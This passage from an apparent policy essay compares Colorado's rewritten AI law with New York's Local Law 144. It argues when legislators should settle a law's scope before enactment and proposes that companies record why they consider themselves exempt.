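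The task force had judged the difficulty of each term fairly well, but sorting the terms by difficulty did little by itself to settle them. The new law came fifteen months after the task force's report, and the harder disputes ended only when legislators dropped the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk management programmes. Further negotiation probably helped. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the changes to a bipartisan committee's report. The court order and the approaching start date also put pressure on everyone to finish.

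Legislators passed a new scope in only two weeks once they had removed the main duties. This suggests that much of the earlier argument over scope was really about those duties, although the lawsuit makes it hard to be sure. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes the new scope as narrower, but Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) says the law still applies broadly to AI in consequential decisions. Colorado kept many of the companies in scope but requires much less of them, whereas New York kept its duties and applied them to fewer employers.

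### When to settle the boundary first

The two laws suggest that a boundary deserves early and careful work under three conditions:

- Penalties depend on it. New York can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, and Colorado's new law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.
- The companies it covers classify themselves. Any doubt about the wording then tends to favour the company, and outsiders may never learn how it resolved that doubt.
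- A mistake would be hard to reverse, because companies have invested in complying with the wording or because nobody is likely to discover what it missed.

The third condition often decides the matter. Suppose a law would prevent $1 million of harm a month, and legislators could spend six more months on its definition. The delay would cost $6 million in lost protection. Suppose also that the extra work would reduce the chance of a serious gap by 40 percentage points, and that such a gap would cost $500,000 a month until somebody closed it. If m is the number of months the gap would last, the delay is worthwhile when

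0.4 × $500,000 × m > $6 million

which means when m is more than 30. These numbers are invented, but they show why the speed of correction matters so much. New York's rule had been in force for 41 months by December 2026, and its definition was still the same.

New York's department published two drafts, held two hearings and twice delayed the law's start, and its second draft was narrower than its first. It still didn't settle who checks an employer's decision that the law doesn't cover it, which would have been a better use of the time.

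People who prefer to start early argue that guidance, audits and courts can correct a rough definition more easily than legislators can perfect one in advance. Legislators can't foresee every product, and arguments about imaginary cases take up time that officials could spend on real ones. New York's department improved the technical half of its definition after reading public comments, and it could widen the other half without a new law. The last rulemaking took less than seven months from first draft to final rule. Provisional definitions also rely on later correction.

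This argument is convincing when the mistakes are visible. A company needlessly covered by a broad definition will complain, hire lawyers and ask for an exemption. But when a definition is too narrow, the people it leaves unprotected often don't know they have anything to complain about. The comptroller's audit found serious faults, but most of the attention went to complaints and to companies that had published something.

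Courts are similarly limited, because they can interpret a definition only when somebody brings a case. Applicants cannot sue under Local Law 144, and only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law. The Colorado court that blocked the old law in April did so before anyone could apply its definitions. Guidance can also come too late to help. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026), Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by 1 January 2027, the same day those requirements are due to begin.

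Legislators could make later correction more reliable by requiring companies to record why they consider themselves outside a law, as the EU's AI Act does for exemptions from its high-risk rules. Under a similar rule, the employer in the example would have to file a short statement that its software counts for 30% of the decision. The department could then inspect a random sample of these statements. If many employers used weights just below the limit, the department would know which part of the definition to change.
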